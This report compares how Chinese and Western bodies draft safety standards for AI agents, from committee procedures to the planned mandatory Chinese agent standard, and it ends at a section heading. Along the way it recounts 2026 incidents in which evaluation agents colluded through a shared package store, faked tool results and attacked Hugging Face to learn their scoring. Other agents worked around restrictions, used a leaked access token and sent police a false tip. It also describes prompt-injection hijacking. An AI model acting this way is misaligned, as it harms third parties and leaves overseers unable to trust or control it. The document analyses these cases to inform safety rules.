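# How China and the West write safety standards for AI agents

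## What is a safety standard, and what should one for an AI agent say?

A standard is a document that sets out agreed requirements, methods or definitions. Standards set the size of a sheet of office paper, the thread on a bolt and the amount of current that may leak from a kettle. Committees write them, and many of their members work for companies that the standards will affect. A safety standard aims to prevent injury or damage, and a security standard aims to prevent people from causing either deliberately.

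Committees are now writing safety standards for AI agents, which are systems built on an AI model that use tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to take actions towards a goal with limited human supervision. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list frameworks, drafts and initiatives from Singapore, China and the United States in a report on managing the risks of agents that came out of a conference in Singapore. The people writing a standard disagree and often compete, but they have to write down together what a safe agent is. They may produce a text that changes how companies build and run agents, or one that every company already satisfies.

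### Standards, regulations and consensus

The usual definition of a standard comes from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. In the version reproduced by HL7 UK, a health-data standards group, a standard is a document, based on consensus and approved by a recognised body, that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. The goal is a "maximum degree of order in a given context". Order is different from safety, so a standard for bolt threads can meet this definition without preventing any injuries if its only purpose is to make the bolts fit.

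HZN's *Concepts, terms, definitions*, a glossary from Croatia's national standards body, describes a regulation as a document of binding legislative rules that an authority adopts. The glossary also separates a technical specification, which prescribes requirements, from a code of practice, which only makes recommendations. Either can be a standard, so calling a document a standard doesn't show whether it sets requirements. In ISO's drafting language, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, and a company can conform to a standard without following its recommendations.

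The organisations that run the committees are called standards bodies. ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, work internationally. CEN and CENELEC are their European equivalents, and SAC oversees the national system in China. In the United States, a private body called ANSI accredits many separate developers to write the standards.

Consensus in these organisations means general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from "any important part of the concerned interests", according to WMIA's *US/TAG Glossary*, which explains the terms that American delegates meet in ISO work. A lone academic who objects once does not break consensus, but a large company or a national delegation that objects at every meeting may well do so. Members also vote, and under the ISO and IEC procedures that Metanorma hosts, a simple majority of the participating national members that vote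 is enough unless the rules set another threshold. A chair who faces steady opposition to a particular number therefore has an easy way out, which is to replace the number with an adjective.

Conformity assessment means checking whether something meets a standard. The maker, an outside laboratory or a regulator can do it. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025) gives advice on writing documents that people can check against, and covers both requirements and test methods. But ANSI, summarising ISO's rules, notes that a committee wanting to add further conformity assessment requirements must put them in a separate document or part. A committee could therefore write a good requirement for agents and a good test for it without anyone having a duty to run the test.

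### How a voluntary document comes to bind

Nobody has to follow a standard merely because it exists. Most of the force comes later and from somebody else.

The clearest way for a standard to gain force is through law. In HZN's glossary, a technical regulation can refer to a standard or incorporate its content, and American states do this when they adopt the National Electrical Code, which a private association writes. The European Union presumes that a product following certain standards meets the corresponding legal requirement, and China makes some of its national standards mandatory outright.

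Governments also make standards binding through what they buy. US federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive data must buy products that have passed testing against a federal standard, FIPS 140, so vendors who want their business conform, and often sell the same product to everyone else. Private contracts can have a similar effect. A shop's agreement with its bank requires it to follow the payment card industry's data security standard, even though in most places no statute does, and a shop that refuses cannot take cards.

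After something has gone wrong, a judge deciding whether a company took reasonable care will often look at the relevant standard, and a company that ignored it will have to explain why. Following the standard is not always enough. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held a tug company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Hardly any tug line supplied radios then, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can lag behind what reasonable care requires.

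Insurers can be the strictest readers of a safety standard, since they pay for the failures. In the 1890s, badly made wiring was burning down buildings that American fire insurers covered, so they backed the laboratory that became UL, whose mark is still on electrical goods.

All these routes depend on a text that someone can check against the facts. A buyer can write "passes test X" into a contract and refuse a delivery that fails, but "takes security seriously" is too vague to be of much use to an insurer.

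Many standards for agents have purposes other than safety. Two of the best known are interoperability standards, which let products work together. The Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent lets agents pass messages and tasks to one another. Companies seldom need pushing to adopt these, because products that don't connect to others are hard to sell. Following a safety standard costs a company money, and much of the benefit goes to people outside the company. Progress on interoperability standards is therefore little evidence of progress on safety standards, and it may even make safety standards more urgent. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, warns that if standardisation makes agents almost effortless to connect, the resulting economy of agents could grow complicated faster than anyone builds safeguards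 for it.

### Four ways an agent can fail

Bengio and colleagues define agents as systems that autonomously plan and act to accomplish complex goals. They match ten hazards with ten principles for dealing with them. A committee can sort most of what can go wrong into four groups that need different remedies.

An outsider can hijack an agent, commonly through prompt injection, in which the attacker plants text in a web page, email or file and the agent follows it as if it came from the user. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a researcher got Anthropic's programming agent to run an attacker's code up to 80% of the time when the agent was asked to summarise a web page. Anthropic replied that the agent was behaving as designed. That may be true, but without an agreed requirement there is no settled way to say whether an attack success rate of up to 80%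 counts as a defect in the agent.

An agent can have more access than its task needs, and the fault often lies with whoever set it up. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real companies' systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The standard remedy is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task needs. Bengio and colleagues call this one of the clearest areas of emerging agreement, but they divide the work among developers, deployers and cloud platforms, so a drafter still has to decide which of them a mandatory requirement applies to.

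The agent can also do something that nobody told it to do. And many agents together can fail in ways that no single agent would. Tomašev and colleagues mention collusion and coordination failures, and add that responsibility becomes hard to trace when many parties contribute to an action. Two incidents from 2026 illustrate these last two groups.

**The Hugging Face break-in.** In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must exploit a known flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, investigated what happened over six days at OpenAI's premises. (Two of them are from METR, an independent evaluator, and one is from Redwood Research; OpenAI agreed the scope and could redact non-public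 information.) Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They noticed traces of other agents in a shared store of software packages and began using the store as a message board. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it. Roughly 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. They apparently hoped to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

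No outsider hijacked these agents, so a standard about prompt injection would not have covered the case. A simple least-privilege rule might not have either, because the agents could leave messages in the store using only the permissions they needed to install packages. A record-keeping rule would have needed to require a log that the agents could not alter, rather than just a log, because about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined contained tool results that the agents had faked, all on a small scale.

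In October 2026 Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed less severe cases, which the company judged to have had minimal real-world impact. In the best-known case, an automated test required Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, the model submitted a tip saying that it might have information. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying things and making destructive submissions, but did not rule out submitting forms.

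The site marked the tip as spam and no detective saw it. Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip, and the police called the delay unacceptable. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company described most of the October cases as "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping". In another case, a model took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. The police tip is a different problem, and a more useful one for anyone drafting a standard, because the agent did something harmful that was not on the list of forbidden actions in its instructions.

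### Five tests of a meaningful requirement

A clause in a standard for agents can look perfectly respectable and still do nothing. Five tests help to tell the difference.

1. The drafters name a hazard, so that a reader knows which harm the clause should prevent.
2. They state what must be true of the agent, or of the system around it.
3. An outsider can check it, without having to take the developer's word.
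4. It goes beyond current practice.
5. Missing it has consequences, such as a lost contract, a fine or a product that cannot go on sale.

Standards bodies' own rules give the third test some support. According to HZN's glossary, a technical specification should indicate, whenever appropriate, how to determine whether a product fulfils the requirements. A committee has little control over the fifth test, because consequences come from the laws, contracts and insurers that use the standard. But it can make the standard impossible for them to use.

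The clause "agents shall be appropriately secured" is worded as a requirement, but it doesn't specify a hazard, which could be a hostile web page, a careless employee or the agent's own persistence. It also states no condition, because "appropriately" leaves that decision to the developer. Two honest auditors could inspect the same agent and disagree about whether it complies. Everyone can claim to meet such a clause, so it requires nothing beyond current practice. OpenAI could have claimed to meet it on the morning of 8 July, when it had set up its agents to run separately from one another, but the agents found each other a few hours later.

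Laws often use vague words like this, and some of those laws are enforced effectively. European data protection law requires "appropriate" technical and organisational security measures, and in 2020 the British regulator fined British Airways £20 million for falling short. The vague word worked because the regulator could investigate, impose fines and decide case by case what the word meant. A standards committee has no such powers. It usually supplies the detail that the law leaves open, so a standard that only repeats the law's adjective adds nothing.

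By comparison, IEC 60335-1, the general safety standard for household electrical appliances, limits the leakage current of a portable appliance that relies on an earth connection to 0.75 milliamps. The hazard is electric shock. People begin to feel a current at around half a milliamp, and at around ten their muscles can lock and they cannot let go. The tester runs the appliance at slightly more than its normal load, lays metal foil over any plastic surfaces a hand might touch, and measures the current that gets through. Any competent laboratory can do this and should get close to the same result. An appliance that fails does not get a certification mark, large retailers may refuse to stock it, and in many countries the authorities can order it off the market.

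Only the fourth test is difficult to apply. Reputable makers have met limits of this kind for decades, so the clause requires nothing new of them. It is useful now because it keeps cheap appliances that fail the limit out of the shops and stops engineers from saving a little money on insulation. Whether a requirement goes beyond current practice therefore depends on whose practice is considered and at what time.

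A committee could write a hijacking clause in the same form as the leakage clause. It would choose a set of prompt injection attacks, state the highest success rate they may have against an agent, and have an outside laboratory run them. The clause would pass the first three tests, and the fourth too if the committee set the rate low enough. But the result would hold only for the attacks in the set, and an attacker, unlike electric current, can read the standard and look for others.

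## How does China write a national standard?

In China, the state runs the system that produces national standards. Ministries commission many of the standards. Committees of officials, state institutes, universities and companies write the text, and a government agency approves it. The legal basis is the Standardization Law, which the national legislature passed in 1988 and revised in 2017. NPC Observer's *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China*, a page on the law's history, gives the vote on the revision as 148 to 1.

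### Five tiers and three codes

The revised law, available in English as AppInChina's *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), recognises five tiers of standard. National standards apply across the country. Ministries write industry standards for their own sectors, and provinces and some cities write local standards to suit local conditions. Trade associations and learned societies write association standards, mostly for their members, and companies can write enterprise standards for their own products. Ministries and provinces could previously make their standards mandatory, but since the revision took effect in January 2018, only national standards can be mandatory, apart from some exceptions in other laws. Standards in the other tiers may not set lower requirements than a mandatory one.

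A ministry can seek a mandatory standard to protect health, life, property, national security or the environment. It can also seek one to meet the "basic needs of economic and social management", a phrase broad enough to cover most things a ministry might want to regulate. In June 2026, SAC (国家标准委 2026) launched 29 mandatory standard projects. Most concern machines that can cut or crush people, but one covers how online marketplaces publish their checks on sellers.

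The code at the start of a standard's number shows whether the standard is mandatory. GB, short for *guobiao* ("national standard"), marks a mandatory standard, and GB/T marks a recommended one, from *tuijian* ("recommend"). The procedural rules add a third code, GB/Z, for guidance on technology that is still developing. SESEC, a project that the European Union and the European standards bodies fund to follow Chinese standards work, provides these rules in English in *Administrative Measures for National Standards (2022)* (2022).

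Nobody may make, sell, import or provide a product or service that fails a GB standard. A company that does so faces civil liability, a mark on its credit record and, in serious cases, prosecution. The government only encourages companies to use GB/T (recommended) standards. But companies must publicly announce which standards they follow, and they are liable if their products fall short of an announced standard, even a recommended one.

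### The committees with a claim on AI

The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) is China's general market regulator and also runs standards policy. Since a 2018 reorganisation, SAC has largely been the name SAMR uses when it approves projects, assigns numbers and publishes national standards. Technical committees draft the standards, and several of them work on AI.

TC260, the cybersecurity committee, matters most for agent safety. Its chairman is Wang Jingtao, a deputy director of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), according to the agenda SESEC published for the committee's spring 2026 meeting. The CAC is the internet regulator and polices both online content and data security. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), part of the industry ministry, is the committee's secretariat. SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026) reports that by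 April 2026 TC260 had published more than 400 national standards and had over 80 in development.

CESI also runs the secretariat of TC28/SC42, the AI subcommittee of the national information technology committee. It is the counterpart of the ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, and its work includes terminology and testing AI systems. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology set up its own AI committee, MIIT/TC1, at the end of 2024 to write industry standards. The China Communications Standards Association (CCSA), whose members include telecoms operators and equipment makers, writes standards for networks and devices and, increasingly, for the AI that runs on them.

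In August 2026, an industry ministry official said China had nearly 200 "key" AI standards, according to China Daily's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). The figure doesn't measure safety, because it counts standards for data formats or chip performance as well as those for preventing harm.

For a mandatory standard, the ministry responsible for the subject runs the drafting, the comment process and the technical review, and it may delegate this work to a committee. This gives the CAC an unusually strong position in cybersecurity, because it can propose a mandatory standard, hand the drafting to a committee that its own deputy director chairs, and later enforce the result.

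### From proposal to release

Anyone in China, including a private citizen, can propose a national standard. Officials or the relevant committee assess whether the standard is necessary and feasible, and the formal application then goes to SAC with a draft attached. SAC has a specialist body review the application and asks the public for comments, generally for at least 30 days. Outsiders therefore learn of a project only after someone has written a first draft.

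If SAC approves the project, it issues a plan with a number. The first item in the June 2026 order is the mandatory standard on the security of agent applications, numbered 20263116-Q-252. The number consists of the year and a serial number, then Q for *qiangzhi*, "mandatory", and 252, the code of the department that owns the project, in this case the CAC. Recommended projects have a T instead of a Q, as in 20261217-T-469, a cloud computing project listed in SESEC's *National Standards Projects under TC260 as of Apr 2026* (2026). The plan also names the lead drafters. For the agent standard, they are the state-owned operator China Mobile, CESI and CNCERT, the national computer emergency centre.

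The lead drafters have a lot of power because they choose the structure and the starting numbers, and everyone else responds to those choices. Under TC260's rules, as translated by SESEC, the lead organisation must advertise publicly for participants. Participants must already belong to one of TC260's working groups and must send technical staff who can stay for the whole process.

The drafters write a draft standard and explanatory notes, which must cover the tests behind the requirements, a comparison with foreign standards, and how the drafters dealt with serious objections. In TC260, the working group discusses the draft and votes on whether it is ready for public comment, which generally lasts at least 60 days. China also notifies the World Trade Organization of drafts of mandatory standards, so foreign governments can object.

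The committee then holds a technical review. Under rules that SAMR's predecessor set in 2017, at least three quarters of the members must vote, at least two thirds of the voters must approve, and no more than a quarter may object. If no committee exists for the subject, a panel of at least 15 experts, none of whom may have drafted the text, does the review. The panel first seeks consensus, and if it has to vote, approval requires three quarters of the votes. The committee thresholds are close to those of ISO and the IEC, which approve a draft international standard if two thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against.

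A specialist body checks that the approved text followed procedure, is technically sound and is consistent with the law. SAC then publishes recommended standards, but mandatory ones need approval from the State Council, China's cabinet, or a body it authorises. The procedural rules allow 18 months from plan to submission for a recommended standard and 24 for a mandatory one, with extensions of six and 12 months respectively. SAC gave the agent standard 18 months.

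TC260's secretariat can act faster by publishing a practice guide, a non-binding document that needs none of these steps. TC260's *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a draft guide on securing AI applications, describes the practice guide series as a way to offer practical guidance on laws, standards and current incidents. A guide is sometimes a first step towards a standard. In March 2026, TC260 published a draft guide on home camera security as the basis for testing under a new labelling scheme, and within weeks one of its working groups was considering a proposal to turn it into a national standard.

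### Who may join, and what happens to an objection

A national committee has at least 25 members. According to *如何申报国家级 TC 委员*, a guide for applicants from Shenzhen's market regulator (深圳市市场监督管理局), a member must work for an organisation legally established in China, have that employer's backing and have at least five years' experience in the field.

Foreign companies can take part through their Chinese subsidiaries. TC260 opened to them in the mid-2010s, according to *TC260 New Committee Opened To Foreign Participation* by USITO, which represents American technology companies in Beijing. A 2017 official policy, 国家标准委's *外商投资企业参与我国标准化工作的指导意见*, gives foreign-invested companies the same treatment as domestic ones. It excludes the Chinese branches of overseas companies, which are not separate legal entities, so a developer with no subsidiary in China has no seat on the committee.

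TC260 formally set up Working Group 9, on AI security, in spring 2026. Its chair is Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The group started with 89 member organisations, including the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell, Siemens and Fujifilm. Membership does not guarantee a role in drafting, however. Forty-one organisations drafted the 2025 standard for generative AI, and none was a foreign company.

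On 18 July 2026 WG9 met at Zhou's laboratory and voted to seek public comment on six guidance documents about the use of AI in broadcasting, education, finance, health care, emergency management and government. 新浪网's *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (2026), which a news-digest account posted on the Sina portal, reports the decision without giving a vote count.

The vote is evidence that consensus procedures operate inside the state-led system. The members discussed the drafts clause by clause, and the chair did not simply announce the outcome. But these were GB/Z documents, which nobody has to follow, so a member with doubts had little reason to oppose them. Drafts that the regulator badly wants would be a better test of how much influence an objection has.

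The agent standard is one of these. When WG9 considered the CAC's proposal in spring, some participants argued that the definition of an agent was unclear, that the technology was immature and that binding rules could hold back innovation. SAC still approved the project as mandatory in June. WG9 was also discussing a mandatory standard for AI companions that imitate people when the CAC issued its final regulation on them in April. SESEC expected the drafters to revise the standard significantly to fit the regulation. In both cases, WG9's members could still influence the details, but government bodies decided whether there would be a binding standard.

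The formal rules also let bodies above the committee settle disputes. If serious objections arise before a project starts, SAC can have the committee mediate and write an opinion. In a major dispute over a standard, SAC organises consultations, and if these fail the matter goes to a coordinating body under the State Council. A company that objects to a draft can therefore delay it and may get it changed, but it cannot count on a stalemate to block it.

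### How a recommended standard became an entry ticket

TC260 has already taken one set of AI requirements from a quick technical document to a national standard. In August 2023 the CAC and six other agencies brought in interim rules on generative AI. Providers whose public services could sway opinion or mobilise people had to pass a security assessment and file with the authorities, but the rules did not set criteria for passing.

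TC260 supplied the definition. It published a first version in October 2023, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023). The final text followed on 29 February 2024 as TC260-003, which CSET translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). By May 2024 TC260 had turned it into a draft national standard. SAMR and SAC issued the finished standard on 25 April 2025 as GB/T 45654-2025, and it took effect that November.

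TC260-003 had less formal standing than even a recommended standard, but it called for providers to carry out its assessment when they filed and to submit the report. The CAC and its provincial offices made that report part of the application, so a company that ignored TC260-003 could not lawfully open its service to the Chinese public. The CAC counted 302 services that had completed filing by the end of 2024, before the national standard existed.

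GB/T 45654 keeps this link. Its introduction, in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), says the standard is mainly for services that can shape public opinion and is meant to support "filing and registration management". Filing is for new models, and registration is a lighter procedure for products built on a model that somebody else has filed. The T in GB/T means the standard is still voluntary on paper.

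The core of the standard is a list of 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as infringing intellectual property, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two risks, inaccurate and unreliable content, apply to services with higher safety needs, such as medical information. Providers must prepare several sets of material before the assessment.

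| What the provider prepares | Minimum size | What the assessor does | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | Samples at least 1,000 for checking by hand and 1,000 for checking by software | At least 90% of answers show none of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | Samples at least 300 | Model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | Samples at least 300 | Model refuses at most 5% |

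The provider must also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords, update it every week, and refresh the question banks every month. For training data, a provider may not collect from a source if more than 5% of a sample is "illegal and unhealthy", and after filtering, at least 96% of a sample of 4,000 items must pass a manual check.

The 90% mark applies to the model's own output, before any filtering. A provider can therefore pass with a model that gives a forbidden answer to one in ten of these deliberately difficult questions, and rely on filters to catch those answers. A model that refuses anything sensitive will fail, because the test also includes questions it should answer, which must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects.

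The 90% clause does rather well on the five tests of a meaningful requirement. It names its hazards and sets a condition that an outsider can check. The pass mark is a requirement in the main text, although the test method and the two refusal rates are in an appendix for reference only. A service that misses the mark may not launch. The provider writes the question bank, which is a weakness, but regulators do not rely on it alone. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that CAC officials were testing models from ByteDance, Alibaba and others with batches of questions, many on politically sensitive subjects.

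It is harder to judge whether the standard goes beyond current practice. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft it, and companies don't often agree to requirements their own models would fail. But the final version is stricter than the 2024 draft in places, with more detail on keeping personal information and copyrighted work out of training data. CSET questions how far the stricter parts can be enforced, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

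The bigger reservation is about which hazards the standard covers. The Chinese word in the title, *anquan*, means both "safety" and "security", and here it also covers the security of the political order. The first group of risks includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and harming the national image, alongside terrorism, obscenity and false information. Tests must include at least 50 questions on each risk in that group and on each kind of discrimination, but need only 20 on each of the other risks. CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* remarks that the idea of safety in a companion draft on training data includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

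The method could work for other hazards, but the drafters applied it unevenly. They also require providers to monitor what users type to prevent injection attacks, which are a serious hazard for agents. To check this, the assessor reads the provider's documents and logs to confirm that it can detect such attacks, but nobody has to test the model by attacking it. The drafters did not have agents in mind, since they define a generative AI service as one that provides content to the public. An agent that deleted its user's files would lose no marks on any of the question banks if it wrote nothing objectionable.

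## What do China's standards require of AI agents?

By early December 2026, China had no mandatory standard for AI agents in force. SAC commissioned one in June, and the drafters have until the end of 2027 to finish it. Chinese bodies had otherwise issued only guidance, policies and voluntary pledges on agents, most of them between March and July.

| Date (2026) | Document | Issuer | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
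| 22 March | Advice on using OpenClaw, an open-source agent | CNCERT and an industry association | Advice |
| 31 March | Draft guide on OpenClaw-type agents | TC260 | Draft of the July guide |
| 8 May | Implementation Opinions on agents | CAC, planning agency, industry ministry | Government policy |
| June | GB/Z 185, agent interconnection | SAMR and SAC | Guidance only |
| 27 June | Plan for *Basic security requirements for agent applications* | SAC | Mandatory once finished |
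| 1 July | Guide on deploying and using agents | TC260 | Non-binding practice guide |
| 29 July | Draft guide on agent interaction | TC260 | Draft, non-binding |
| Autumn | Projects on the Model Context Protocol and agent interfaces | Industry ministry | Proposed industry standards |
| November | Self-discipline pact on agents | 20 organisations | Voluntary pledge |

### Advice for people who run agents

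The rush began with OpenClaw, a program that connects a language model to a computer and lets it run commands, open files and control the web browser. People in China nicknamed it "lobster", and by spring the country's big cloud companies offered one-click installation. Cui (2026), in *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*, reports that many copies were connected directly to the public internet, where attackers could reach them.

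On 22 March CNCERT and the Cyber Security Association of China published security advice on OpenClaw for users, companies, cloud providers and developers. They told ordinary users to install OpenClaw on a dedicated device or a virtual machine (a simulated computer that runs inside a real one), according to Newsgd's *China releases OpenClaw security guidance for users, cloud providers, developers* (2026).

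That clause does well on the five tests, although users who ignore it face no consequences. The hazard is clear, because an agent on someone's everyday laptop can reach their email and saved passwords, and so can anyone who takes control of the agent. The condition is clear too, and a visitor with no technical training could check whether the agent runs on a dedicated machine. The clause also went beyond what many users were doing, since many had left their copies open to the internet.

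TC260 published its own draft nine days later, on deploying and using "OpenClaw-type" agents, and took public comments until 15 April. Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2026), an entry in a database of digital regulation, treats this draft as the first stage of the guide that TC260 issued on 1 July. The final guide dropped OpenClaw from its title and covers intelligent agents in general. It was finished three months after the draft, faster than the normal procedure allows for a national standard.

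The July guide covers how individuals and organisations can assess, deploy, operate and decommission an agent safely, according to USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*. Decommissioning matters because a forgotten agent may still hold working passwords. In April, an industry group, 中国人工智能产业发展联盟 (2026), had published a guide on similar topics, including self-check rules for installing, using and removing agents of this type.

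These guides mostly address deployers, the people who run agents. This makes sense for problems of access, since deployers decide which files and accounts an agent can reach. Deployers can do much less about an agent that works around a restriction instead of stopping, because that tendency comes largely from how the developer trained the model.

### How the identity scheme works

On 8 May the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission (the planning agency) and the industry ministry issued their *Implementation Opinions* on agents. Chinese ministries use "opinions" to set priorities for officials and industry, not to set technical requirements. The *Implementation Opinions* define agents as "intelligent systems with autonomous capabilities for perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution", in the translation by Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics. The word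 "execution" seems to exclude a chatbot that only answers questions. It is still unclear how much autonomy makes something an agent, and a mandatory standard will have to specify this because the definition determines who must comply.

The three bodies also called for progress on key national standards, including those for connecting agents to one another. A month later SAMR and SAC approved the *Agent interconnection* series. Nobody has to follow these documents, although press reports make them sound stronger by calling them "national standards". 科技日报's *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* (2026), in a state-run science newspaper, describes them as technical guidance documents and gives their number as GB/Z 185-2026, in which the Z means they are voluntary. It counts eight documents, while 赵 (2026), in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列7项国家标准发布*, a report for the news agency Xinhua, counts seven. Both list the same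 seven subjects: overall architecture, identity codes, identity management, and how agents describe themselves, find each other, interact and call tools.

CESI led the drafting, with Huawei, Tsinghua University and the software company Inspur among the participants. The project began with an initiative that CESI launched with more than 80 organisations in 2025. That December, six months before the documents came out, 27 of these or similar organisations became the first pilot users.

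The scheme is easiest to follow through an example. Suppose a retailer wants its purchasing agent to book deliveries with a courier company's agent.

1. The retailer registers its agent and gets an identity code for it, much as the owner of a website registers a domain name. The code goes with an account, which ties the agent to the organisation behind it.
2. The agent receives a credential, which it can show to others as proof of its identity. In most systems of this kind the issuer signs the credential cryptographically, so that anyone can check it and a forger cannot easily copy it.
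3. The courier does the same for its own agent and publishes a description of what that agent can do, in a format that other agents can read.
4. The retailer's agent searches for an agent that handles deliveries and finds the courier's.
5. Each agent checks the other's credential, and if both are genuine they exchange messages about the job.
6. To complete the booking, an agent calls a tool, such as a payment service. The tool can check which agent is calling and keep a record of its code.

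Most of this chain exists to make agents work together, and the safety benefit comes from the first two steps and the checks that depend on them. According to 新浪网, SAMR said it approved the series partly to prevent identity spoofing and data leaks, and partly to connect systems that could not share information. The industry ministry gives similar reasons in Yicai's *智能体互联网从概念走向落地，首套国家级标准体系出炉* (2026). It adds that MCP and Agent2Agent, the best-known protocols abroad, have not won general agreement and do not fully meet the industry's needs.

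A committee can specify identity well. The hazard is impersonation, the condition is that an agent must present a valid credential, and a laboratory can test this with forged ones. Few agents carried identity codes when the documents came out, so the scheme also went beyond existing practice. The weakness is again the lack of consequences, although a company with enough market power could impose them. If a large payment platform refused to deal with agents that had no code, developers would register their agents within weeks, even though the Z in the standard's number marks it as guidance.

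By the end of the year this was still some way off. Xinhua's *工业和信息化部：依托标准牵引智能体技术创新* (2026) reports that in July TC28/SC42, the national AI subcommittee, handed out the first identity-code "nodes", presumably the points that issue or look up codes. In November Ao Li, a vice-president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, said that connecting agents across companies and platforms was still at the stage of technical verification. Cao's *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China's first connectivity standard* (2026) reports that the state broadcaster described the framework as covering all agents, but that was still an ambition.

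A credential shows whose agent this is, but it doesn't show what the agent will do next. An agent that follows malicious text on a web page keeps its valid credential while it works for the attacker. Many agents also act on websites built for people, where nobody asks for a credential. Zhao Zhiguo, a former chief engineer of the industry ministry, argued in Economic Daily's *筑牢智能体发展安全防线* (2026) that agents operate systems in such a human-like way that trust based on identity may stop working. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip through a police form in Philadelphia. If the site had been able to read an identity code, the police might have learned who sent the tip that same day instead of two months later, but the code would not have stopped the agent from sending it.

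### Security for the connections

On 29 July, TC260 published a draft guide on agent interaction that addresses the security of the same chain, and allowed two weeks for comments. The draft covers identity checks, access control, secure communication, registration, discovery and tool calls, both between agents and between agents and outside tools. It is meant to reduce the risks of identity spoofing, unauthorised access and "cascading hallucinations", according to MLex's *China seeks views on AI agent interaction security standard* (2026).

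In a cascading hallucination, one agent makes up a fact and passes it to a second, which treats it as established and acts on it. The result can be harmful even if no single agent behaves very badly, and testing each agent on its own could miss the problem. The draft is one of the few Chinese documents to address a failure that arises between agents, but it is a practice guide, so its safeguards are only recommendations.

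The industry ministry proposed projects for industry standards in the autumn. One batch that it opened for comment included security requirements for applications that use MCP, and a classification of agent interfaces with basic requirements for them, according to DoNews's *AI智能体标准立项，安全治理从模型走向接口协议* (2026). These are proposals to start writing the standards. The ministry wants a security standard for MCP even though it had recently promoted a Chinese series that competes with MCP. Chinese developers use MCP, and an agent that connects to a malicious tool through it is at risk whichever protocol officials prefer.

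### The mandatory standard

The mandatory standard is *Basic security requirements for agent applications*, which TC260 is developing for the CAC. SAC's June order gives it 18 months, the longest schedule in the order, so it is due for submission by the end of December 2027. An extension could add another year, and the government would still have to approve the text and give companies time to adapt, so companies are unlikely to have to comply before 2028.

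The drafters do not appear to have released a text for public comment by early December 2026. *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (2026), published in People's Posts and Telecommunications News, a newspaper under the industry ministry, describes a standard for agent products and services offered to the public. The drafters want to turn broad safety limits into requirements that a laboratory can test. Regulators would then use these requirements for supervision, technical evaluation, and deciding which products may enter the market.

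All of that suits the third and fifth tests, and the first looks promising too. The article names four threats: information leaks, loss of control over permissions, misuse of tools, and deviation from intent. A hijacked agent deviates from its user's intent, but so does an agent that decides, without being hijacked, to do something its user never wanted. If the final text covers both, China would have a binding rule about the second kind of failure, which standards writers find hardest to deal with.

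The fourth test will be difficult. China Mobile, one of the lead drafters, sells AI services, and the objections about innovation raised in the spring remain. The article itself includes a promise of "reasonable" room for new technology. Under that pressure, a committee could write a standard full of checkable requirements that every large Chinese developer already meets.

The standard is also limited to public-facing agents, and neither of the two best-documented incidents of 2026 involved one. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a private evaluation, and Anthropic's model wrote to the Philadelphia police during an automated test. A Chinese developer whose internal agents did the same would seem to fall outside the standard, as would an agent that a bank builds for its own staff, even if it has access to customers' accounts. A rule for public services is easier to enforce,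 because the regulator can see the product and order it offline, but much of the risk comes from agents that the public never uses directly.

#### From standard to filing

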